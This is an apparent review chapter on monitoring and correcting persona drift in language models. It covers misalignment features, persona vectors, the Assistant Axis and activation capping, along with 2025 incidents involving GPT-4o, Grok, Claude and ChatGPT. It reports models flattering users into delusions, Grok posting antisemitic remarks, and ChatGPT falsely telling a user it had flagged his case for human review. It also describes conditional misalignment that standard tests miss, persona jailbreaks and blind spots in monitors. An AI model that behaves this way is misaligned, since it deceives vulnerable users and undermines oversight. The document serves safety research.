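GPT-4o's weights are private, so outsiders could test these claims only on other models. Arditi and Chen (2025) had independently begun similar work on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, reported in *Finding "misaligned persona" features in open-weight models*. They fine-tuned both models on bad medical advice and trained autoencoders with about 131,000 features. The features whose activation rose included one in Llama for requests to play an evil DAN and one in Qwen for fictional villains such as Sauron.

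They then deleted ten relevant features from a single layer of each misaligned model. Misalignment fell significantly but not to zero, so other parts of the network must contribute. In Llama, the same features also rose by a surprising amount after fine-tuning on good data, though less than after bad data. This result matters more for monitoring, because an operator who fine-tunes a model for an innocent purpose may need to reset the monitor's thresholds afterwards.

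In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) ran a larger replication on four models. They compared each model trained on bad answers with one trained on good answers in the same field (medicine, law or security), so that changes due to the subject would cancel out. They asked each model eight open-ended questions, 30 times each. An answer counted as misaligned if a judge model scored it below 30 out of 100 for alignment and above 50 for coherence.

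| Model | Highest misalignment after bad fine-tuning | Highest from steering one feature | Features that caused misalignment, of those tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.08% | 24.58% | 4 of 33 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 26.67% | 16.25% | 5 of 25 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 27.50% | 35.00% | 7 of 39 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 35.00% | 62.08% | 9 of 29 |

In both Gemma models, steering with one feature did more harm than any of the fine-tuning. To check whether steering in general caused the harm, the team steered three of the models with 50 random features each, drawn from the same lists of features that had risen. The average random feature produced at most 0.20% misalignment, compared with 2.22% to 4.63% for features chosen by their descriptions. How far a feature had risen did not predict how much harm it caused, so step 3 of the Wang procedure is needed after step 2.

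The repair also worked in Llama and Gemma 2 models trained on bad medical advice. In Llama, strengthening a feature for claims about the assistant's role cut misalignment from 22.92% to 1.67%. In Gemma 2, strengthening a feature for polite expressions of uncertainty cut it from 27.50% to 1.25%. Models trained on bad security advice were harder to repair. The share of incoherent answers did not change in any of these cases.

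Vetter and colleagues also searched a million web documents to learn where these features come from. The documents that activated them most included fan-site pages about villains, accounts of coercion and bitter political blogs. Training on these documents did not reliably misalign the models, but training on questions and answers that GPT-4o-mini wrote from them produced misaligned answers up to 10.83% of the time. One reading is that fine-tuning attaches an existing character to the assistant's role. If so, a model without harmful fine-tuning also contains the character, and a conversation might bring it out.

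### Persona vectors

Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025. The method starts from a trait that researchers can describe in words, so they don't have to train an autoencoder, which takes a lot of compute, and then search its latents for the ones that matter. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) sets out the steps.

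To find a vector for evil, the researchers write one prompt that asks for an evil character and another that asks for a harmless one. The model answers the same questions under both, for instance what to do with a neighbour's lost wallet full of cash. The evil character keeps the cash and returns the empty wallet. A second model scores each answer from 0 to 100, once for the trait and once for coherence, and the researchers discard answers that fall short on either. They average the activations at one layer over the tokens of the remaining answers and subtract:

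v = h̄⁺ − h̄⁻

Here h̄⁺ is the average with the trait and h̄⁻ is the average without it. Whatever the two sets share, such as the English language and the subject of wallets, largely cancels out. Any other consistent difference stays in the vector, so if the evil answers are also ruder, the vector will partly measure rudeness.

To steer the model, the software changes each activation h at that layer to:

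h + c × μ × v / ‖v‖

Dividing v by its length ‖v‖ leaves only its direction, and μ is the average length of an activation at that layer. With c = 0.1, the push is a tenth of that average length. To monitor the model, the software calculates the activation's projection onto v without changing the activation.

The method needs little data. Moskvoretskii and colleagues generated 100 answers for each side of the contrast, from 20 questions and five wordings of the instruction. Lu and colleagues applied the same pipeline to 240 traits. The method can fail when a model refuses to generate the examples. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, tried to extract 53 traits from two open-weight models, but OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b refused to answer whenever the system prompt contained the word "evil", so there were no answers to average. A vector taken from a fine-tuned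 variant of the model did work in the original, but an operator would first have to fine-tune an evil variant.

A persona score can measure a trait poorly even when there are plenty of examples of that trait. *Neural Transparency* (2025) compared persona scores with system prompts written to call for a trait at five levels of strength. The scores rose with the level, but the relationship was notably weak for hallucination. The researchers attribute this to the complexity of hallucination, which made the sample answers too varied.

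A vector can also steer a model well while pointing well away from the direction that a monitor would ideally read. In OLMo-3-7B, an open model with public training checkpoints, Moskvoretskii and colleagues could extract working vectors after 0.22% of pre-training, and these still steered the finished chat model. Yet the earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with those from the end of pre-training, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. The early appearance of working vectors supports the view that personas exist before post-training, and it gives some hope that a vector will still work after a model update.

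### From a fine-tuned model to a live conversation

Diagnosing a fine-tuned model involves comparing it with the original on the same questions, so differences in subject matter don't affect the result. In a live conversation, the weights stay fixed but the text changes with every message. If latent #10 rises, the model may have adopted a villainous persona, or the user may have pasted in a villain's speech for an essay on *Othello*.

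Wang and colleagues ran one experiment that comes close to live monitoring. They collected 15,000 jailbreak prompts from the internet and 15,000 ordinary instructions, and had o3-mini label the prompts that described a rule-breaking persona. The highest activation of latent #10 in a prompt separated persona jailbreaks from ordinary instructions with an AUROC of 0.96, so a randomly chosen persona jailbreak scored higher than a randomly chosen ordinary instruction 96% of the time. The AUROC for separating persona jailbreaks from other kinds of jailbreak was 0.93.

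So the latent responds to context as well as to changed weights, which is the most important property for a live monitor. But an AUROC summarises performance across all thresholds, so it doesn't give the false positive rate at the one an operator would use. The ordinary instructions also came from Alpaca, a general set of chatbot training tasks. A fairer test would include requests like a novelist asking for help writing a convincing murderer.

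Another limitation is that the experiment measured activations on the user's prompt. A model can process a request for an evil character and then refuse it, so activations on the prompt don't establish that the model will adopt the persona. Arditi and Chen measured activations at the last token before the answer, because they found that it carried a lot of information about the coming reply. That position would suit a live monitor, which could take one reading per turn before the user sees anything, though they used it only to compare fine-tuned models.

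The projection is also untested on long conversations. Wang and colleagues trained their autoencoder on stretches of 1,024 tokens, and the examples they used to compare models contained at most a system message, one user message and one reply. Persona drift can take dozens of turns, during which the projection might fall slowly, jump at one message or vary with the topic. Tests on single questions can't show which of these happens.

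The misalignment score could miss an AI companion that flatters a user into a delusion. Persona vectors are more promising for this case because researchers can build one for sycophancy directly. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) also suggests that persona directions can help probes for deception and sycophancy work on new datasets. Wang and colleagues describe their own case as relatively straightforward, since they knew which misbehaviour to look for, a grader could easily spot it, and they had a copy of the model from just before it went wrong.

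The strongest argument for trying anyway comes from models that pass standard tests but misbehave under other prompts. *Conditional misalignment* describes a version of GPT-4o trained on a mixture of 90% insecure code and 10% harmless chat. It gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of the standard questions, but to 25.0% when a system prompt told it to format its answers as Python strings. Further training on harmless chats, the kind of repair that had worked quickly for Wang and colleagues, removed most of this misalignment but not all of it. After 10,000 examples, the rate of misaligned answers with that system prompt had fallen to 0.41%, still about ten times the rate without it.

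No set of test questions can cover every cue that might set off such a model, but a runtime monitor is running when the cue arrives. The activations may also retain a trace of the old training. When Wang and colleagues repaired their insecure-code model with good health advice, its misalignment score fell to 0.5%, but latent #10 never returned to its original level. This latent might jump when a cue appears. That is a guess, but an operator with access to the weights could check it with little effort.

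Steering is harder to apply in a deployed service than detection. Dupré la Tour restored the assistant persona at every token, in models he already knew to be misaligned. A live service that did the same would mostly be steering healthy conversations, including the novelist's, and any loss of quality would affect all of them. Activation capping, which Lu and colleagues tested on the Assistant Axis in January 2026, is designed to avoid much of this loss.

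## 2025: How companies corrected personas in live products

While researchers were finding personas in model activations, companies were correcting persona failures in products that millions of people used. They changed the text the model read, restored older weights or handed the conversation to another model. The companies gave the dates and order of these repairs, but rarely reported how often the bad behaviour occurred before and after.

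### GPT-4o's sycophantic update

OpenAI regularly retrains the models in ChatGPT without renaming them. An update to GPT-4o that began reaching users on 24 April 2025 made the model noticeably sycophantic. OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to VentureBeat (2025), users also reported that it supported delusions.

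The rollout finished on Friday. OpenAI watched early usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that the model wasn't behaving as intended. Late that night the company changed the system prompt. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable. The first correction came about three days after the first users received the update, and the rollback was complete about five days after.

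The system prompt mitigated this failure but did not cause it. OpenAI's early assessment was that a combination of training changes caused it, though each had looked beneficial alone. During reinforcement learning, the model's score came from a mixture of reward signals, and the update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so this signal probably rewarded agreement. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. In its first, shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said only that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

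This was a chance to learn how well a prompt can correct an assistant that training has already changed. OpenAI said the new prompt quickly mitigated much of the harm, but it published no measurements. It went ahead with the rollback the next day, so it evidently didn't think the prompt was enough.

OpenAI had tested the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Such trials rely on measures like thumbs-up ratings and preferences between two replies. These are much the same kind of signal that had helped make the model sycophantic, and a flattering persona tends to score well on them. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy to weigh against the good ratings, and it released the update.

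OpenAI later said that it would add such a test and let personality problems block a launch. It could also have tried model diffing with a sycophancy vector, since it had the model from before and after the change, but its post-mortem doesn't mention such a check. It is unknown whether this would have detected the problem in April, but the result would at least not have depended on what users enjoyed.

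### Grok and the forgotten instructions

Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, replies publicly to posts on the social network X that mention it. On 8 July 2025 it posted antisemitic remarks, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". The company apologised late that Friday, Engadget reported in *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*.

In its technical account, xAI traced the posts to a software update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July. The update caused the code that prepares Grok's input to append old instructions that the company no longer meant to use. Staff noticed bad replies the next morning. The company switched Grok off on X at about 3:13 p.m., some 16 hours after the update. If "morning" means morning in California, staff noticed the problem at least three hours before the company switched Grok off.

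To find the cause, xAI ran ablations, removing parts of the instructions and checking how the replies changed. It blamed three lines. One told Grok that it wasn't afraid to offend people who are politically correct. The other two told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and be engaging. According to xAI, these lines led Grok to put engagement above its values and to reinforce whatever views a user had already expressed, including hate speech earlier in the same thread. Microsoft had seen Bing copy its users' tone in 2023, but Grok was explicitly instructed to do so.

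The company deleted the whole block, then simulated the posts and threads that had triggered the failure to confirm that Grok now answered them properly. By this account, text in the model's context caused the failure, and removing that text fixed it.

xAI had also changed Grok's public system prompt on Sunday 6 July. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported in *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* that the new lines told Grok to assume that viewpoints from the media were biased, and not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, linked the Hitler posts to this public change. The company removed the line about political incorrectness on Tuesday, according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). So it made two text corrections at nearly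 the same time, and an outsider can't separate their effects.

Neither change fully explains Grok's behavior. *xAI updated Grok to be more 'politically incorrect'* describes posts in which Grok repeated antisemitic stereotypes about Hollywood in the days before xAI published the new lines. Unless xAI was using those lines before it published them, something else also contributed.

The company also said that the cause was independent of the underlying language model. That is true in the sense that the weights hadn't changed overnight, but the appended lines only called for an engaging character who isn't afraid to offend. None of them mentions Hitler, so that part came from what the model had learned in training. A different model given the same three lines might only have been rude. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR that he wasn't surprised by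 the posts because such models first train on unfiltered online data.

The New York Times provided better evidence that the prompt matters. Its reporters asked Grok 41 political questions through the API, using system prompts that xAI had used at different times. The Decoder reported that with the May prompt, Grok declined to say whether the political left or right had been more violent since 2016, but with the 6 July prompt it took a position. The results show that changing the prompt can shift Grok's stated opinions, but the reporters didn't test the three lines that xAI blamed, and xAI published no results from its own ablations.

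The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* reports that after the apology, the public prompt again allowed politically incorrect claims, but now only if "empirical evidence, rather than anecdotal claims" supported them. This is at least consistent with xAI's view that the appended block was mainly at fault.

The name "MechaHitler" persisted after the fix. On 15 July xAI explained that its newest model, Grok 4, had no surname, so when users asked for one, it searched the web, found the meme and gave that name as its answer. The blogger and software developer Simon Willison (2025) reproduced the explanation and considered the most relevant repair to be another prompt change, which told Grok to rely on independent analysis and not on beliefs that earlier versions had stated. A model that can search the web can pick up a persona from reports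 of its own past failures. A monitor that reads only the system prompt and the user's messages would miss this, because the text arrives with the search results.

The appended block also makes prompts harder to audit. In May, after Grok had brought up "white genocide" in unrelated conversations, xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt and began publishing its prompts. But the July instructions came from another part of the code, so the published prompt presumably would not have included them. The operator has to check the complete text that reaches the model. This is easy because software can compare the assembled instructions with an approved copy before every reply, and it doesn't require a theory of personas.

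### Claude's long-conversation reminders

OpenAI and xAI changed their prompts after something had gone wrong, whereas Anthropic has used reminders as a precaution. In autumn 2025, the system prompts Anthropic published for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 on its website and mobile apps ended with a warning that Claude might forget its instructions over a long conversation. According to the prompts, Anthropic might therefore add a set of reminders to the end of the user's message, inside tags marking them as a long-conversation reminder. Claude should follow the reminders if they are relevant and otherwise continue as normal.

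The only trigger in these prompts is conversation length, with no set number of turns or tokens and no mention of a detector that must first find drift. This makes the method closer to Xie and colleagues' self-reminder, which wraps every message, than to Leins and colleagues' monitoring loop. Anthropic's stated reason, that the model may forget its instructions, also resembles Li and colleagues' attention-decay hypothesis.

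The prompts describe the reminders' purpose but don't include their wording. The instructions that Claude might forget range from avoiding emojis to looking after the user's mental health. One is to watch for signs of mania, psychosis or a loss of contact with reality, even if the conversation started with "seemingly harmless thinking", and to share any concerns openly. This is sensible when a conversation is drifting into a shared delusion, but a reminder to do so could be jarring in a long conversation about a fantasy novel.

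Users complained that the reminders made Claude suspicious or cold. These complaints don't show how often this happened, or whether a reminder was responsible in a given case, but the reminders' placement makes the complaint plausible. Text at the end of the latest message is the last thing the model reads before it replies, so an instruction to look for trouble is more prominent there than it was in the middle of a long system prompt. The reminder is also inside the user's turn, so someone who shares a poem and wants encouragement may seem to the model to have asked for scrutiny.

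Anthropic partly protects against this in its prompts. It tells Claude where the reminders come from and to ignore them when they don't apply. It also asks Claude to keep a warm tone in emotional conversations and to express concerns without infantilising the user. All of this relies on the model's judgement of what is relevant, but Anthropic uses the reminders because it doesn't fully trust that judgement late in a conversation. An outside detector could decide when to send one, but it would also make mistakes.

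The tags also create a security problem. A user can type them into a message, so the model needs some way to recognise a forged reminder. A separate channel for the operator's messages would be safer than a label inside the user's text.

Anthropic revises its prompts periodically, so the prompts from autumn 2025 don't show whether it still sends these reminders a year later. Researchers tested similar corrective messages under controlled conditions in 2026.

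### A million words of agreement

Reminders can act on a conversation without detecting a problem, but the case of Allan Brooks shows that a problem can also be detected without any action being taken. Over nearly a month in the spring of 2025, ChatGPT persuaded Brooks that the fate of the world depended on him. It told him that he had discovered critical weaknesses in the internet, encouraged him to build a tractor beam and a personal energy shield, and urged him to contact the US National Security Agency. Fortune (2025) reported that when he realized he had been misled, he was shaken and worried that he had an undiagnosed mental disorder.

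Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, obtained the transcripts with Brooks's permission. They run to over a million words. In *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, Adler (2025) dates Brooks's experience to May 2025. By then OpenAI had withdrawn the sycophantic update, so going back to the earlier model had not removed the danger.

Adler ran some of OpenAI's own classifiers on part of the conversations. OpenAI had developed them with the MIT Media Lab, used them to study emotional well-being among ChatGPT users, and published them in March 2025. Each one checks a message for a particular behaviour, such as validating the user's feelings. In one sample of 200 messages, more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages showed "unwavering agreement" with Brooks and more than 90% affirmed his uniqueness, according to *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT's delusional spirals*.

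These figures don't measure the classifiers' accuracy, because Adler already knew that the conversation had gone badly and the published results include no comparable rate for healthy conversations. Someone who asks for help with a job application may also get replies that agree with them and praise what makes them special, so a single flag would be weak evidence of a problem. A run of flags across most of 200 messages is much stronger evidence, and an operator could set a threshold for such runs after measuring how often they occur in ordinary use.

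Detecting the problem was the easier part. OpenAI had called the joint work with MIT a first step and made no commitment to use the classifiers in ChatGPT. Futurism noted that if the company was using them, it hadn't said so. Even if the classifiers had run throughout the month, flags that were only logged would not have changed the next reply. A flag has to lead to action, such as a corrective message, a change of model or a review by a person who can intervene.

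Brooks then tried to report the conversation himself by telling ChatGPT that OpenAI needed to know about it. ChatGPT replied that it was escalating the matter for internal review. When he asked whether this was true, it said that his distress had set off an automatic flag and that it had triggered another one manually. A few hours later it told him that the conversation was "marked for human review as a high-severity incident". OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT can't trigger a review or see whether the system has flagged a conversation, so it had made up these claims and was still telling Brooks what he wanted to hear.

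He also wrote to OpenAI's support team, describing severe psychological harm. Support replied with instructions for changing the name ChatGPT used for him. When he objected, he received a general message about hallucinations and a suggestion to give bad responses a thumbs-down. He tried a third time, attaching files of excerpts, with no better result. The company now had an explicit report from the person harmed, which is stronger evidence than any classifier score, but no one with the power to act seems to have received it.

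Adler recommends that companies give a chatbot an accurate list of its own features, test whether it describes them honestly, and staff their support teams for users in crisis, none of which requires a better detector.

### Sending sensitive messages to another model

That autumn, OpenAI connected detection to an automatic response. ChatGPT already had a router, which chose between a fast chat model and a slower reasoning model based on the context of the conversation. On 2 September, OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) that it would soon use the router for safety as well. When the system detected, for example, "signs of acute distress", it would send the conversation to a reasoning model such as GPT-5-thinking, even if the user had picked another model. OpenAI said that in its tests these models followed safety guidelines more consistently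 and resisted adversarial prompts better.

Unlike a reminder, routing has a model with different weights write the reply, so it is suitable when the original model's training is part of the problem. The conversation history is a weakness of this approach because ChatGPT can switch models mid-chat. The new model then presumably reads the old one's replies, including any flattery or false claims, and has to avoid continuing them.

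By late September the trigger had broadened. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, responded to strong reactions from GPT-4o users in a statement that Willison (2025) reposted. He said that OpenAI was testing the system on conversations that touched on "sensitive and emotional topics". He explained that the router decided message by message, that each switch was temporary, and that ChatGPT would name the active model if asked. The Decoder reported that users had identified a model called "gpt-5-chat-safety" behind some of the replies.

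A trigger that covers emotional topics, not just acute distress, affects many more harmless conversations, such as one with a person grieving for a parent. The lack of a visible notice makes this worse for users who chose GPT-4o for its manner and get a reply from a different persona. They can ask which model is active, but the answer may be wrong. Brooks got made-up answers when he asked ChatGPT about its own workings. A system can prevent errors about which model is active by putting the model's name in the context.

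OpenAI described the trigger in terms of the user's distress or the subject of the conversation, whereas the classifiers that Adler ran score what ChatGPT writes. For much of the month, Brooks was presumably more exhilarated than distressed. A router triggered by signs of distress could leave such a conversation alone until the delusion collapses, while a monitor that scored how much the model agreed with the user would have had something to flag much earlier.

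On 3 October, about a month after the first announcement, OpenAI updated GPT-5 Instant, ChatGPT's fast default model, and began sending sensitive messages there instead. In a support document quoted in BleepingComputer's *OpenAI confirms GPT-5 is now better at handling mental and emotional distress*, the company said the new version performed as well as GPT-5 Thinking on these questions.

The company published figures for the updated model later that month, in OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025).

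| Subject | Automated test: share of replies meeting OpenAI's guidelines, August model → October model | Experts' ratings: reduction in undesired answers compared with GPT-4o | Live traffic: estimated reduction in replies that fall short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and delusions | 27% → 92% | 39% | 65% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 77% → 91% | 52% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% → 97% | 42% | about 80% |

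The rise from 27% to 92% is less impressive than it looks because the August model was bound to do badly on the tests. *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that OpenAI built the mental health and emotional reliance tests around cases where its existing models were not yet giving ideal answers. The experts' ratings show a smaller improvement, though they compare the new model with GPT-4o, not the August version. The experts also agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time about whether a reply was desirable, so clinicians could still disagree about replies that fully met OpenAI's guidelines.

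Georgetown Law published a criticism that OpenAI had not described in detail how it identified problematic conversations. Santa Clara University quotes Adler's earlier, broader point that companies are more inclined to publish results that reflect well on them. The improvement is probably real, since three kinds of measurement show a change in the same direction, but all three come from OpenAI.

All of them measure how well a model replies, but none measures how often the router recognised a sensitive message or switched models unnecessarily. OpenAI estimated that only about 0.01% of messages showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. It acknowledged that catching a useful share of such rare cases means accepting some false positives, but it gave no false-positive rate.

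In December OpenAI removed much of the system. According to a release note dated 11 December, quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs*, OpenAI ended automatic switching to reasoning models for people on the free plan and on Go, a cheap subscription. This also ended the routing of distressed users on those plans, although Plus and Pro subscribers kept the router, The Decoder reported. OpenAI said that free and Go users preferred the ordinary chat experience, and that the new default, GPT-5.2 Instant, now scored better on safety benchmarks.

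Losing the router may matter little for safety, because since October it had been sending sensitive messages to the Instant model, and these users now got an Instant model for everything. If the default model handles distress as well as any other, a detector that can make mistakes adds little. But safety then depends on a single model, and an update to the default model caused the trouble in April. If that happened again, a separate model that OpenAI had not updated at the same time would still be available.

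### Carrying context between conversations

A router that decides message by message can miss a risk that only becomes clear over time. A question about medicine doses may look ordinary unless the system knows that the same person wrote about suicide two days earlier. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) describes the company's next change, which addresses this problem with "safety summaries". A model trained for safety reasoning writes short factual notes about earlier warning signs. The system keeps these notes for a limited time and gives them to ChatGPT only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. OpenAI also trained ChatGPT to use this context to calm a situation down or withhold dangerous details.

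Safety summaries are a form of counter-prompting used only when triggered. They give the model facts about the user and leave it to infer what those facts imply, whereas Anthropic's reminders restate how the model should behave. If the facts are correct, safety summaries should produce fewer irrelevant warnings than reminders based on conversation length alone.

OpenAI tested the changes on difficult simulated cases. Within a single long conversation, safe responses improved by 50% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 16% in cases of harm to others. Across several conversations with GPT-5.5 Instant, they improved by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 52% in cases of harm to others. OpenAI didn't give the starting scores, so a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%.

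In more than 4,000 evaluations, the summaries averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety but only 4.34 for factual accuracy. Inaccuracy matters more in these summaries than in a single reply, because a mistaken note that someone has talked about hurting others could make ChatGPT wary of that person in later conversations, and the person may never learn why. OpenAI found no meaningful preference between replies with and without the summaries in everyday chats, but an average over those chats would barely change if a few people had false notes.

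The summaries cover self-harm and harm to others. OpenAI has said it may try similar methods for biology and cybersecurity, but did not list delusion or emotional reliance among the next steps. A user like Brooks, who was flattered for weeks and threatened nobody, would probably not have a summary.

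## January 2026: Measuring and limiting drift along the Assistant Axis

OpenAI's router and classifiers screened for particular problems, such as distress or flattery. In January 2026, Lu and colleagues published a more general measure of how far a model has moved from its default assistant persona, whatever it has moved towards. They also introduced activation capping to limit that movement. The team, which included researchers at Anthropic, worked on three open-weight models: Google's Gemma 2 27B, Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B.

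### A cast of 275 characters

To locate the assistant among a model's characters, the team first collected responses from the model playing other characters. With help from Claude Sonnet 4, they listed 275 roles, from consultant and editor to ghost and hive, and wrote five system prompts for each. They also wrote 240 questions that different characters should answer differently, such as how they view people who take credit for others' work. Asking every question under each of the five prompts gave 1,200 responses per role. For the default assistant, they asked the same questions once with no system prompt and four times with prompts such as "Respond as yourself", which gave another 1,200.

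Models don't always accept a role, so a judge model sorted the responses into those that fully played the role, those that showed some of its traits but still identified as an AI, and those that didn't play it. The team dropped the last group and kept the other two separate, so the robot role could produce both a "fully robot" vector and a "somewhat robot" one. For each group with at least ten responses, the team averaged the middle layer's activations over every response token to get a vector. This left 377 to 463 vectors per model.

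The researchers then applied principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of points varies most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variation, and so on. Four directions accounted for 70% of the variation between role vectors in Gemma, eight in Qwen and 19 in Llama, which is few for vectors with thousands of entries. In ordinary chat replies, though, the persona directions explained only 19.4% to 33.6% of the variation in activations. The rest probably reflects content and syntax.

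The first component was much the same in all three models. Evaluators, reviewers and consultants were at one end, and bards, ghosts and leviathans were at the other. The default assistant was very close to the consultants' end. On a scale where the two most extreme roles are 0 and 1, it was 0.03 from the nearer extreme, compared with 0.27 to 0.50 on each of the next nine components. So the main way roles differ is in how much they resemble the assistant.

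Lu and colleagues didn't adopt this component as their axis, because in another model the largest variation between roles might be something else. They subtracted two averages instead:

v = h̄ₐ − h̄ᵣ

Here h̄ₐ is the default assistant's average activation and h̄ᵣ is the average of the fully role-playing vectors. Their difference is the Assistant Axis. Persona vectors come from the same kind of subtraction, but for a single trait. The team computed a separate axis for every layer. At the middle layer of each model, the axis had a cosine similarity above 0.71 with the first component.

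### Pushing models along the axis

The axis is a difference between averages, which might not affect behaviour, so the team tested it by steering the models along it. They chose 50 roles close to the assistant, such as debugger and lawyer, which the models normally accept while still calling themselves AI. When asked its name in the debugger role, Qwen gave its real name. When the team steered it away from the assistant, it said it was Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. When they steered it further, it said it was "C-17", a coder who prayed to the god of the code. Qwen tended to adopt human identities, and Gemma nonhuman ones. Llama adopted new identities most often, and about half of them were human. Under the most extreme steering, Llama and Gemma wrote mystical, poetic prose.

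Steering towards the assistant made the models much less likely to give harmful answers to persona-based jailbreaks. The steered models usually redirected the request without refusing it. When playing an eco-extremist, for example, Llama normally suggested sabotage and cyberattacks, but with steering it suggested boycotts and reports to regulators.

Much of the Assistant Axis seems to exist before post-training. The researchers took the axis from chat models and used it to steer the base versions of Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 as they completed sentences such as "My job is to". Steering towards the assistant end produced more completions describing therapists and consultants and fewer describing people with a religious purpose. Post-training apparently builds the assistant on helpful human characters already represented in the base model, which may be why models from three companies have such similar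 axes.

### Drift by topic

Lu and colleagues tested whether models leave the assistant persona without a jailbreak by simulating conversations in which Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or GPT-5 played the user. The four subjects were coding, writing, therapy-like talks and philosophical discussions about AI. For each subject, the team wrote five user personas with 20 topics each and ran 100 conversations of up to 15 turns. The model under test had no system prompt, so the experiment measured movement away from its trained default.

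Coding and writing conversations drifted slightly but stayed within the assistant's range. In the therapy-like and philosophical conversations, the projection fell much lower, even though nobody was trying to break the model's rules. This happened with all three models and all three simulated users.

For each point on these curves, the team averaged the activations at that turn over all conversations that had lasted that long, then projected the average onto the axis. A smooth decline could therefore come from conversations that each dropped suddenly, but at different turns. The paper also traces a few individual conversations. Llama's projection did decline slowly in one of them, but a handful of traces can't show which pattern is more common.

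The team also sorted the user messages into clusters and compared those followed by the lowest and highest projections. Four kinds of message preceded low ones:

- Pressure on the model to reflect on its own workings, for instance by telling it that it was still hedging.
- Demands for an account of inner experience, such as what the air tastes like when the tokens run out.
- Requests to write in a specific voice.
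- Vulnerable personal disclosures, such as a user's account of hands that shook too badly for a pottery class.

Technical questions, how-to questions, and requests for checklists or edits kept the model near the assistant end of the axis. Writing conversations were stable on average, but requests for a particular voice move a model away from that end. A monitor could therefore raise a false alarm when a novelist asks for a rougher, more ironic narrator.

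### What the latest message can predict

The researchers next tested how well the user's latest message alone predicted the model's position. They converted each message into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and fitted a regression on 15,000 messages. R², the share of variation that the regression accounts for, was 0.53 to 0.77 for the position of the next reply and 0.10 for the change from the previous reply.

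The high figures support the researchers' view that the latest message matters more than the model's earlier position. But the messages came from four very different kinds of conversation, so some of the predictive success may come from distinguishing coding conversations from therapy ones. The low R² for the change in position is weaker evidence than it seems, because a change depends on two positions and the latest message carries information about only one of them. The change is also usually small in a conversation that stays on one subject. R² would therefore probably be low even if the user's messages caused all of the drift.

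The number of turns is therefore a poor trigger for an alarm on its own. So is a single low reading, because the model may return to the Assistant persona when the user next asks a practical question. An operator could wait for several low readings in a row, but would then act later.

An alarm based only on position would also respond largely to subject matter. If a text model that needs little compute can predict most of the reading from the user's message, the activations add information only through the 23% to 47% of the variation it can't predict. An operator could try subtracting the expected position for each message and flagging only replies that fall well below it. A reply to a bereaved user would then be flagged only if it fell well below the usual position for such replies. This might cut false alarms, but if a model typically answers bereaved users badly, the method would treat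 bad answers as normal.

The right threshold also depends on the product. *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (2026) reports that simulated user messages changed a role-play persona's behaviour scores significantly more than an assistant persona's. People who chatted with the role-play persona were also worse at predicting its behaviour. A companion app that used an office assistant's threshold would probably get many alarms from ordinary variation.

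### Distance as a warning of harm

Lu and colleagues used two-turn conversations to test whether a low position predicts harm. The first turn combined one of the 275 roles with one of ten harmless questions, making 2,750 openings. They followed every opening with each of 440 harmful questions, such as how to make a ransomware attack succeed. They took the projection from the first reply and judged harm in the second. This is a sensible test for an alarm, which has to warn before the harmful reply.

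Squaring the correlations of 0.39 to 0.52 between position on the axis and harmful answers gives 0.15 to 0.27, so position accounts for roughly a sixth to a quarter of the variation in harmfulness between openings. The angel and demon personas were about equally far from the assistant, so their difference in kindness must lie mostly along other directions.

Distance works better as a first filter. Replies near the assistant end rarely led to harm, so an operator could skip most of them and send only the distant ones to a slower check of their text. That check shouldn't rely on the persona's description. In *Persona Non Grata* (2026), a conscientious and agreeable persona on Llama 3.1 8B gave the fewest unsafe answers of any persona when induced with example dialogues, but the most when induced by steering, exceeding even a persona that combined narcissism, manipulativeness and psychopathy.

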